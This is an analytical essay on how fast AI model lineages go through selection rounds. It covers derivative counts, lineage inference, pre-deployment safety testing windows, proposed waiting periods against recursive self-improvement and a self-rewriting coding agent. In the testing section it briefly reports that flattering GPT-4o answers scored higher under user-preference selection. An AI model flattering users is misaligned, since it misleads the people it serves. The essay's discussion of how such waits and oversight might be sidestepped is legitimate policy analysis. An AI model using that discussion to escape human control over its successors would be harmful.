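In August 2026 Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models, while Alibaba claimed more than 300,000. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* gave both figures and noted that Hugging Face's data leave out models distributed elsewhere, while Alibaba runs its own platform, ModelScope. CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, also said the lower figure covers only Hugging Face.

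Derivatives on other platforms probably explain some of the gap, but an earlier figure suggests that they don't explain all of it. In January 2026, KrASIA's *Qwen tops global open-source models* reported more than 200,000 derivatives and attributed the number to Hugging Face. But Hugging Face's summer report says Qwen gained 180 to 210 derivatives a day from January to July, which implies that the same counting method would have found only about 110,000 at the start of the year. The larger figure was nearly double the smaller one in both January and August. A steady ratio is more likely to come from a difference in definition than from a mistake in one of the counts, unless KrASIA attributed Alibaba's number to the wrong company.

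One possible difference is the treatment of grandchildren. Hugging Face's report lists Unsloth as a separate source and says that many of its versions extend the Qwen family. This suggests that Hugging Face credits a derivative to the owner of its immediate parent. A fine-tune of Unsloth's copy of Qwen would then count toward Unsloth's total, whereas a count of all descendants would include it under Qwen.

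Counting more models doesn't by itself change the generation time, which depends on the ages of parents. But if the uncounted models are mostly grandchildren, a study that uses the smaller count will make the Qwen family look shallower than it is.

### Working out parentage from the models themselves

Researchers can fill some of the gaps by examining the files. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) studied 317,133 language models, of which 52.7% didn't state how they had been made. Their program identifies the method, such as fine-tuning or merging, from which settings appear in a model's configuration file and from the tags on its page. Derivatives tend to lose general settings and gain ones specific to a task or a type of compression. On a test set of 16,579 models, the program was right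 83% of the time, compared with at most 68% for guessing from a model's siblings.

Filling in the missing methods more than quadrupled the number of traceable chains, from 31,795 to 131,788. The paper's abstract calls this an expansion of 75.9%, but that figure is the new chains' share of the final total.

The result is open to some doubt because the correct answers in the test came from keywords in names, tags and documentation, and the test used only models with complete records, which may be easier to classify than those with incomplete records. The original snapshot also contained 1,048,575 models, exactly the number of rows that fit below the header of an Excel sheet, so a spreadsheet may have cut it off. More importantly for generation time, the program works out how a model was made but not which model it was made from, so it can't restore a missing middle generation.

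Finding the parent itself requires comparing models. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short distance, so a model's closest neighbours are likely to be its parent and offspring. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* reports that this approach recovered every link in its test trees. But distance is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show which model came first. For open models, upload dates can often show the order. manlius, who writes a newsletter on complex systems, describes the Model Atlas project as combining distance with upload dates, and warns that two very similar models are not necessarily parent and offspring. They may be siblings, or two checkpoints from one run.

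The paper's own method doesn't need the weights. It measures how much probability each model gives to the correct answers on several tasks. Training on a task raises that probability, and later descendants keep part of the gain. For a model and a candidate parent, the score is

s = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δₘᵢₙ|)

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the model's largest and second-largest gains over the candidate on any task, and δₘᵢₙ is its smallest gain, which is negative if the candidate does better. A true parent should differ from its offspring on one task only. The invented example below is a model that learned translation from a parent that had already learned maths.

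| Candidate parent | Gain on maths | Gain on translation | Gain on summaries | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True parent | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Grandparent | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| The model's own offspring, trained on summaries | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The program, TRACE-Edge, then picks the tree with the highest total score. A variant called TRACE-Set first lists the tasks each model seems to have learned, then looks for a parent whose list is one task shorter. The researchers tested both on 25 small trees they had built and compared them with a simpler method based on how often two models predict the same next word.

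| Method | Parent correct, training examples | Parent correct, new examples | Depth correct, training examples | Depth correct, new examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE-Set | 84% | 50% | 86% | 67% |
| TRACE-Edge | 74% | 56% | 71% | 62% |
| Similar predictions | 62% | 51% | 55% | 47% |
| Assuming every model is one step from the root | 32% | 32% | 32% | 32% |

The columns for new examples are the realistic ones for most of Hugging Face, because outsiders seldom have the exact data used for a fine-tune. If each link has a 56% chance of being right and errors are independent, all three links in a chain are right only about 17% of the time. The depth figures are more encouraging, since a method can count generations correctly even when it mistakes a parent's sibling for the parent. But the test trees had only seven or nine models, every model had learned one new task, and the researchers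 told the program which model was the root.

The tests also included every intermediate model, so they don't show what happens when one is missing. The grandparent's row in the example suggests a way to detect a gap. If even the best candidate differs from a model by clear gains on two tasks, there may have been two rounds of training between them, with the middle model missing from the collection. But a developer who trained on both tasks at once would leave the same pattern.

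Researchers can also test a single claim of parentage with the method in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The method subtracts the offspring's weights from the claimed parent's and adds the difference to the parent's starting weights, which produces a third model that represents what fine-tuning changed. All three models then receive the same test inputs, and their responses are converted into lists of numbers. If the claim is true, the parent's numbers should roughly equal the sum of the offspring's and the third model's. The method was designed partly to detect false claims that present a model's grandparent as its parent, which would omit a generation from the record.

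Checking a whole family this way would take a lot of work, since the 7,544 descendants of Llama 3.1 8B alone form about 28 million pairs. A random sample of a few hundred fine-tunes would be enough to estimate how often uploaders name a grandparent instead of a parent, and researchers could use that rate to correct the average step for the whole site.

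## How many selection rounds fit into a year?

Frontier laboratories currently release models often enough for about six selection rounds a year. A product that updates every five hours could complete up to 1,752. The actual numbers are lower, because a new model completes a round only if someone compares it with alternatives and builds on the winner. Testing also takes time, so doubling training speed would less than double the number of rounds.

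### From days to rounds

If an average of T days separates parent from offspring, then N = 365/T generations fit into a year along one line of descent.

| Pace | T | Rounds a year, at most | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly flagship | 365 days | 1 | Measured and rounded: new whole version numbers came 329 to 392 days apart |
| 60-day successor | 60 days | 6 | Measured and rounded: top models came every 62 days at Anthropic and every 70 at OpenAI |
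| 30-day chain of fine-tunes | 30 days | 12 | Illustration |
| Five-hour checkpoint | 5 hours | 1,752 | Cursor's stated cycle time; a full year without a break is an illustration |

The first two rows use release intervals because the companies don't disclose parentage, and this can overstate the number of rounds. If two teams alternate releases, with one model coming out every 60 days, and each team builds on its own previous model, each lineage goes through only three rounds a year, not six.

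Nobody has measured how long a typical step takes in a chain of community fine-tunes. The deepest line from Llama 3 8B Instruct averaged 13 days or less per step, which would be at least 28 steps a year, but that was the fastest of thousands of lines. The last row assumes that every checkpoint passes its tests and that Cursor never changes the base model, but Cursor did change it in March 2026.

N is a ceiling only for the kind of model that T describes, because laboratories also run selection rounds on unpublished variants between releases.

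### Who does the selecting

At a frontier laboratory, staff choose among candidate models using test results, and customers then choose among the models on sale. The customers' choice completes a selection round only if it affects what the company builds on next.

In live updates, users do most of the selecting, through the edits they keep or the answers they rate. Cursor's cycle produces only one new checkpoint at a time, so 1,752 is the number of generations, and the number of full selection rounds could be far smaller.

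Developers on Hugging Face use downloads, likes and leaderboard scores to choose which models to build on. Few fine-tunes have any recorded offspring, so a lineage that completes twelve selection rounds in a year would be very unusual.

### A thousand variants can be a single round

A thousand fine-tunes of one base model in a week make up at most one selection round, because none of them can build on what another developer learned that week. Improvements in two of these models stay separate until someone merges the models, or starts from one and adds the other's improvement.

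A developer can often choose between a few large selection rounds and many small ones. Suppose a fine-tune takes one machine one day, and the developer has ten machines for 100 days, enough for 1,000 fine-tunes. If they all start from the original base model and the developer compares them at the end, the project has one round. If the developer instead compares ten fine-tunes each evening and starts the next day's batch from the best one, the project has 100 rounds with the same amount of training.

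This assumes that comparing the models takes almost no time. If a proper comparison takes four days, each round lasts five days and only 20 rounds fit into the project. The machines also stand idle for four days out of five. Slow testing therefore pushes developers towards fewer, wider rounds.

### Why faster training helps less than it seems

A cycle has three main parts, and if they follow one another, the number of rounds is

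N = 365 / (training days + testing days + deployment days)

With 30 days of training, 20 of testing and 10 of deployment, a cycle lasts 60 days and about 6 rounds fit into a year. Cutting training tenfold, to 3 days, shortens the cycle to 33 days and allows about 11 rounds, less than twice as many. Even instant training would allow only about 12, because testing and deployment would still take 30 days. The parts of a job that stay slow limit the gain from speeding up the rest, an effect computer engineers call Amdahl's law.

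Once training is fast, the length of testing matters much more. The next table keeps deployment at 10 days and varies training and testing time. The figures are illustrations, although 8 days of testing matches real practice and 28 days matches a real recommendation.

| Testing time | Rounds a year with 30 days of training | Rounds a year with 3 days of training |
|---|---|---|
| 8 days | 7.6 | 17.4 |
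| 20 days | 6.1 | 11.1 |
| 28 days | 5.4 | 8.9 |

If testing takes 28 days instead of 8, the slow trainer completes about two fewer rounds a year and the fast trainer more than eight fewer. So the faster a company trains its models, the more incentive it has to cut its tests short.

### How long testing takes in practice

Companies rarely say how long they test their own models, but some disclose how long outside testers had. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects these disclosures up to April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and a person spot-checked it, so individual entries may contain mistakes. The table gives one outside tester for each model from 2025 and 2026. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, and SecureBio works on biological risks.

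| Model | Release | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | Apr 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days or less |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Nov 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
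| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The median outside test lasts about eight days, which is short compared with the gaps between top models. METR's three weeks with GPT-5 were 19% of the 113 days since OpenAI's previous top model, and UK AISI's three working days with Opus 4.6 were about 4% of a 73-day gap. Outside testing is therefore unlikely to set the pace of releases now. The sample may not be typical, since many companies don't disclose how long testing lasted, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also found that outsiders rarely get access more than a few weeks before launch.

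Testing that overlaps with other work adds less time to the cycle than the testing itself takes. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025, four weeks before release, and Microsoft's testers examined several checkpoints of the same model. But the developer may still be changing the model, so the tested version can differ from the one that customers get.

Short tests also weaken selection. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days, is appropriate for most evaluations. Of the models in the table, only GPT-5 could have met that standard, and only if METR kept its access until release day. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. They usually have no time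 to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed.

The safety lab Apollo Research received a first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, only twelve days before the launch. It expected the necessary experiments to take a long time and declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on 5 February without one, though other tests may have influenced that decision.

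After a test is finished, people also need time to interpret the results. METR shared preliminary findings on GPT-5 six days before release. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, says that some past releases left only hours or days for this step. It asks companies to publish how long their safety teams had to interpret the results.

Careful reviews tend to overrun. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) mentions one that took six days instead of the planned two. It compares fixed-length assessments, which are easy to schedule but likely to end too early, with flexible ones and with evaluators permanently based at the company. Permanent evaluators seem the best fit for short cycles because they don't have to set up again for each model and can examine changes as they happen.

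Governments could lengthen the cycle, but the United States has so far created only a voluntary scheme. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The Next Web reported that an earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. The administration finalised the scheme in August but had not published it when CBS News reported on it in September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Adding a full 30 days to a 60-day cycle would reduce six rounds a year to four, although much of the review could run alongside the company's own tests.

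### Waiting periods

Delaying a model's public release need not slow a laboratory's internal rounds. By July 2026, Anthropic had withheld its Claude Mythos model from the public for four months, but a company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against such delays unless the company also delays development and internal use.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a company that trains a significantly more capable model be required to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks models can't do this yet but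 may be able to soon. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) cites a METR finding that Anthropic's models were already improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

If each model had to help build the next, a 60-day wait would allow at most about six such steps a year, and a 90-day wait about four, however fast the rest of the work became. The table shows how many steps would fit in a year if work on the next model started only when the wait ended.

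| Time to build the next model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| 1 day | 365 | 24.3 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

The wait affects the bottom row most, where AI has made building a model very fast. This is presumably why Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

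**Work can continue with an older model.** This is the main weakness of the proposal as a way to gain time. Suppose a company finishes model A on day 0, needs 60 days to build each new model, and must wait 60 days before using one. It builds model B with help from A's predecessor and finishes on day 60. A then becomes available and helps to build C, which is ready on day 120. The company still finishes a model every 60 days, but it builds each one with help from the model two places back instead of the latest. Only the chain in which one model's abilities feed into another, such as A to C, slows to three steps a year.

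In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate how much such a wait would delay superintelligence. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The total delay was only two or three times the length of a single wait, far less than if every generation had to stop for the full period. Gould and Bostock attribute this to the best model already in use being only slightly behind the newest one.

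Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports similar results from the AI Futures Project itself. In its modelling, a wait of 60 to 90 days delayed the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by a median of three and a half to five months, though the ranges were very wide. Both analyses rely on the same group's modelling, so their agreement adds little confidence.

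Lifland also generously assumed that the wait applies to every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid the wait by taking many small steps. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests a rule that would close this gap. Each new checkpoint would be compared with the last model that completed its wait, so small gains would add up until they triggered a new wait. The wait would start on the day the developer sent an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights. It would last 10 days at first and might rise to 90.

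Under annawang's rule, a company could keep training a checkpoint's own weights during the wait. Blocking that too would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. But allowing this training means a lineage of copied weights could continue at full speed, with new generations every few days. The rule would limit only how soon each checkpoint could help with research.

**Anthropic's own wait is much shorter, at 14 days.** The company has committed to it as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this inadequate and assumes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach dangerous capabilities once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, even if work stops completely during each one. Amodei's answer, as reported by The Straits Times, is that even a limited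 delay stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. Lifland wants a longer period but still sees some value in the 14 days as practice.

Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards. The AI Futures Project estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate. Research continues during the postponement, and the company can use what it learns when pretraining begins.

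The deeper disagreement is about how much time safety work needs. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued for slowing capability gains so that risk prevention could keep up. He considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei answers the worry that even a slowdown would help China by saying that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and therefore wants an immediate pause in AI research while the two countries negotiate.

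## Do more selection rounds a year make models adapt faster?

More selection rounds speed up adaptation only if each round still produces nearly as much improvement as before. American dairy breeders cut the generation time of their cattle by about a third, and yearly gains in milk traits rose by half or more. The link between the number of rounds and the speed of adaptation is weaker for AI. The fastest recent progress at OpenAI came without more frequent releases, which suggests that the size of each improvement can matter more than the number of rounds.

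### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders predict the result of one selection round with a short formula:

R = h²·S

- S, the selection differential, is how far the chosen parents are above the average of their own generation.
- h², the heritability, is the share of the differences between individuals that comes from genes and passes reliably to offspring. It lies between 0 and 1.
- R, the response, is how far the offspring's average is above the average of the parents' whole generation.

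*The effectiveness of genomic selection for milk production traits* estimated a heritability of 0.28 for the milk yield of Korean Holstein cows after their first calf. At that heritability, if the chosen parents are 1,000 kg above average, their daughters should be about 280 kg above average, because the other 720 kg of the parents' advantage came from feed, health and luck.

To predict the gain per year, breeders use a second form:

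gain per year = i·r·σ / L

- i, the selection intensity, is S measured in standard deviations. It rises as breeders keep a smaller share of the candidates.
- r is the accuracy, the correlation between the breeder's estimate of an animal's genetic value and the true value. (It has nothing to do with the growth rate r of a population.)
- σ is the standard deviation of the true genetic values, a measure of how much useful variation there is to choose from.
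- L is the generation interval, the average age of parents in years when their offspring are born.

The second form follows from the first. Suppose breeders judge each animal only by its own performance, which has a standard deviation of σₚ. Then S = i·σₚ and h² = σ²/σₚ², so R = i·σ²/σₚ = i·h·σ. The accuracy r equals h for this kind of selection, so R = i·r·σ per generation, and dividing by L gives the gain per year.

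Halving L doubles the yearly gain if the other three quantities stay the same. They often don't, because the quickest way to shorten a generation is to choose parents before learning much about them.

### What happened when cattle generations became shorter

Dairy cattle provide the best natural test. A bull gives no milk, so breeders used to judge him by his daughters' milk, which meant waiting for them to be born and grow up. Genomic selection replaced most of that wait with a DNA test, which estimates a calf's genetic value by comparing its DNA with that of animals with known records. According to *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle*, the first official American genomic evaluations came out in January 2009. Within a few years, most breedings used bulls that had only a genomic evaluation.

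Breeders measure four generation intervals because they choose the parents of future bulls more strictly than the parents of ordinary cows. *The effectiveness of genomic selection for milk production traits* gives approximate figures for American Holsteins.

| Parents | Interval before genomic selection (years) | Interval five years after (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Fathers of bulls | 7 | 3 |
| Fathers of cows | 7 | 5 |
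| Mothers of bulls | 4 | 3 |
| Mothers of cows | 4 | 3.6 |
| **Average** | **5.5** | **3.65** |

With the same progress per generation, the shorter average interval would have raised the yearly gain by a factor of 5.5/3.65, or about 50%.

In a 2016 PNAS paper, García-Ruiz and colleagues estimated that yearly genetic gain actually rose by 50 to 100% for milk, fat and protein yield. They estimated that it rose threefold to fourfold for traits with low heritability, namely fertility, length of productive life and a measure of udder health. *Assessment of Genetic and Health Management of Tunisian Holstein Dairy Herds* also lists fertility and productive life among the traits that responded most.

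Faster turnover can explain all or much of the gain in yield, but not the threefold rise in the low-heritability traits. If shorter intervals multiplied annual gain by 1.5, progress per generation in those traits must have at least doubled. DNA tests probably made this possible by making selection more accurate, since an animal's own record contains little information about its genes for a trait that depends mostly on its surroundings. The multiples also look large partly because these traits had hardly been improving before.

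French breeders got less from their shorter generations. *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* (Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues, 2019) compared bulls of three breeds before and after the switch to genomic selection. The last column of the table below divides the rise in yearly gain by the rise in turnover.

| Breed | Generations per year, multiplied by | Yearly gain, multiplied by | Gain per generation, multiplied by |
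|---|---|---|---|
| Montbéliarde | 1.7 | 1.50 | 0.88 |
| Normande | 1.9 | 1.71 | 0.90 |
| Holstein | 2.0 | 1.33 | 0.67 |

All three breeds improved more per year but less per generation. One likely reason for the smaller gain per generation is that the estimates used for selection were less accurate. *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* notes that estimates for young animals are less accurate than those for bulls with tested daughters.

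Faster selection also brings its side effects sooner. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* reports that annual milk yield rose 79% between 1964 and 2004, from 6,309 to 11,324 kg, while fertility fell steadily, so that cows in 2004 took about 30 days longer to conceive. Researchers at the University of Minnesota kept an unselected herd under the same conditions as a selected one, and neither its yield nor its fertility changed, so selection caused both trends. If breeders had pursued the same goal with twice as many generations in the same period, they would presumably have damaged fertility about twice as fast.

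Another drawback of more frequent selection is lost variation. Average inbreeding among North American Holsteins rose from 0.12 in 2011 to 0.15 in 2016, and inbreeding tends to reduce σ, leaving less variation for later rounds to select from. Something similar may happen among fine-tunes of one base model, where Vake and colleagues saw improvements in the best benchmark score slow after about a month.

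### When shorter cycles fail

Suppose a developer makes several fine-tunes, and the best one scores 4 points above the average of its batch. If the next batch inherits half of that lead, each round gains 2 points, and 6 rounds a year gain 12. The developer then doubles the number of rounds by hurrying the tests, and the inherited share falls to a fifth. Each round now gains 0.8 points, and 12 rounds gain 9.6. The faster schedule gains more per year only if the inherited share stays above a quarter.

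A fine-tune starts with all of its parent's weights, so it can inherit any real advantage. What it can't inherit is the parent's luck in the test. The inherited share is therefore roughly

h² = real variance / (real variance + variance from luck)

Halving the number of independent test questions doubles the variance from luck. If the two variances are equal at first, the share not due to luck is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. Cutting the test to a quarter of its length, as the developer in the example does, lowers that share to 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2.

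A short test also makes the winner's lead look bigger, because the top scorer is more likely to have been lucky. The lead stays at 4 points only if the developer using the short test also compares fewer variants. The next table assumes that ability and luck are both normally distributed.

| Schedule | Rounds a year | Variants per round | Test length | Winner's lead | Inherited share | Gain a year |
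|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 6 | 20 | Full | 4.0 | 0.5 | 12 |
| Hurried | 12 | 5 | Quarter | 4.0 | 0.2 | 9.6 |
| Short tests only | 12 | 20 | Quarter | 6.3 | 0.2 | 15 |
| Same work, smaller rounds | 12 | 10 | Full | 3.3 | 0.5 | 20 |

The first and last schedules both involve training and testing 120 variants a year, but the last produces far larger gains because developers can build on an improvement sooner. Even the third schedule produces larger gains than the careful one. Random test error cancels out the benefit of doubling the rounds only if it is quite severe or if developers also have fewer variants to choose from.

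A biased test is more dangerous than a noisy one. When OpenAI compared versions of GPT-4o by whether users liked the answers, flattering answers scored higher. If test scores rise as the quality a developer wants falls, the accuracy r is negative, and each extra round of selection makes the model worse.

### Faster releases and the capability index

Epoch AI's capability index allows a rough test of this idea in AI. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, to June 2026. The rate for earlier, non-reasoning models was 6 points a year. Within the newer period, the score rose at a nearly steady rate, even though record-setting models came out more and more often.

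If scores rise in a straight line, shorter gaps between records mean smaller gains per record. Thirteen models set a record in this period. The first six gaps between them averaged 65 days and the last six averaged 41. At 14 points a year, the average gain should have fallen from 2.5 points to 1.6. The actual gain fell less, from 2.3 to 2.0, partly because GPT-5 Pro, the middle model, scored about 2 points below the trend line.

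More frequent releases can also make progress look faster than it is. Suppose a laboratory's technology improves by a steady 14 points a year. If it releases a model every 120 days, its latest public model is on average 60 days old and 2.3 points behind what the laboratory could release. If it releases one every 30 days, the public model is on average only 0.6 points behind. Switching to the shorter interval gives public scores a one-time increase of 1.7 points, although the technology is still improving at the same rate.

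Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) guards against this. It prepared four versions of the data. One draws a straight line from each record to the next and takes a value from it for every day, so a 4-point rise over 100 days counts as 0.04 points a day, whether it came in one release or four. Epoch AI also measured how well eight kinds of curve predicted later scores, and in some versions it weighted the errors by day so that busy months didn't count for more. Its main conclusions were the same in all four versions.

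Three of the four measures in that report showed a clear acceleration, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast as their predecessors. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, put the acceleration in the index at 90% and dated it to April 2024. The fourth measure, based on a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not emphasised. The data from before reasoning models cover only about a year, so the measure could have missed a change. Still, it is plausible that models improve fastest at what developers select for, as cattle did in the traits breeders selected for.

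Records pooled across companies are a poor guide to any one lineage, so the next table uses Epoch AI's scores for the top models of two companies.

| Period | Average gap (days) | Average step (points) | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 (Feb–Nov 2025) | 68 | 2.0 | 11 |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.5 to Fable 5 (Nov 2025–June 2026) | 49 | 3.1 | 23 |
| OpenAI, o3 to GPT-5.2 (Apr–Dec 2025) | 80 | 2.1 | 10 |
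| OpenAI, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol (Dec 2025–July 2026) | 70 | 2.6 | 13 |

At both companies the gaps became shorter and the steps larger. This is consistent with more rounds helping, but the evidence is thin. The uncertainty in each score is about as large as a typical step. Anthropic's later rate also falls from 23 to 15 points a year without Fable 5, which was the first model in a new top tier and came out only 12 days after Opus 4.8.

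The change in training methods may explain both trends. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of forum comments, nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and that each company sped up only once. Many people credit the second speedup to AI coding tools, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. If so, the models progressed faster mainly because reinforcement learning produced more improvement in each round, and the shorter gaps between rounds were at most a secondary cause.

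Scores in November 2026 were above the steady trend. Epoch AI's trend line, extended to 12 November, reaches 168.0, with a 90% prediction interval of 164.5 to 174.1 for the next record. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174 according to Epoch AI's 11 November newsletter, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. One score at the upper edge of the interval doesn't establish a new trend, but Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra's previous record by 5 points, more than twice the recent average step, after a longer gap than usual (67 days).

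### Pretraining improved seven times faster without more releases

A stronger sign of acceleration comes from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training. The loss for each token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and researchers average this over a large body of text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

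On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and argued that developers should use them as a common measure of progress. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen code from OpenAI's own software. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times faster. The yearly improvement in perplexity rose from about 2% to 14%.

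The average gap between OpenAI's top models fell only slightly, from 72 days in 2025 to 68 in 2026. In the breeder's equation, L (generation time) stayed almost the same and the response per generation rose about sevenfold.

One explanation is that OpenAI had a backlog of improvements. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then put two years of research into a single model, Spud, around March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has described Spud in similar terms. If so, the steep part of the curve is largely OpenAI catching up, and progress should slow once it has used up the backlog. Improvements would also have accumulated for two years without reaching a new pretrained model, which can't happen in cattle, where a useful gene spreads only through births.

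Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions two weaknesses in the measurements. The test contains little text, and OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may make scores before and after the change hard to compare. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, and a tokenizer change in 2024 wouldn't explain a break in the curve in 2026.

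Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, but Epoch AI's scores for the two models differ by 27 points.

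A laboratory can make much progress by repeatedly training models of similar pretraining quality. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that among open reasoning models with equally good pretraining, capability scores rose 52% as fast as the best open scores overall (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%). The estimate may not apply to private models, but it suggests that later training and other changes account for about half of the progress.

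It also helps explain why the sevenfold change in loss has no equivalent in the capability index. METR offered another possible reason in a research note of 5 December. Its hypothesis, as reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers, so better pretraining need not produce a matching rise in test scores.

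### Eighty rounds in two weeks

Companies seldom publish both the number of rounds and the total gain. Cursor, for example, didn't say how many cycles produced Composer's gains. Academic experiments are more open. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent that rewrites its own program. One iteration works as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores are more likely to be picked, and agents that already have many offspring are less likely.
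2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes one new feature.
3. It adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes the offspring.
4. The offspring takes a coding test, starting with 10 tasks and going on to more if it does well.
5. If the offspring runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Over 80 iterations, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. In a separate run, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks. The system ran two iterations at a time, so each pair took around eight hours. The average gain on SWE-bench was about 0.4 points per iteration.

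The agents all used existing language models with frozen weights, and only the code around the models evolved. By the definitions used for model lineages, the experiment produced up to 80 generations of agents but no new generations of models. The new features also helped when Zhang and colleagues switched to a different model. Improvements in code can therefore survive a change of base model, whereas improvements stored in the old weights would be lost.

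The comparison experiments are more informative about the value of extra rounds. In one, each new agent was built from the most recent one instead of from an archive. This gives the longest possible chain of generations, but it did worse than the full system. A bad change in such a chain affects every later agent, while an archive lets the search return to an older agent and try another direction. In the other experiment, the original agent made all the modifications without using the improvements it had found. This also did worse than the full system, so inheritance mattered as well as the number of attempts.

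Later systems have changed how parents are chosen. The 2026 survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by its whole clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Cattle breeders did much the same when they judged bulls by their daughters. The clade's performance is a better guide to an agent's value as a parent than the agent's own score, but it can't be measured until the descendants exist.

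### Do designed changes make generation time less important?

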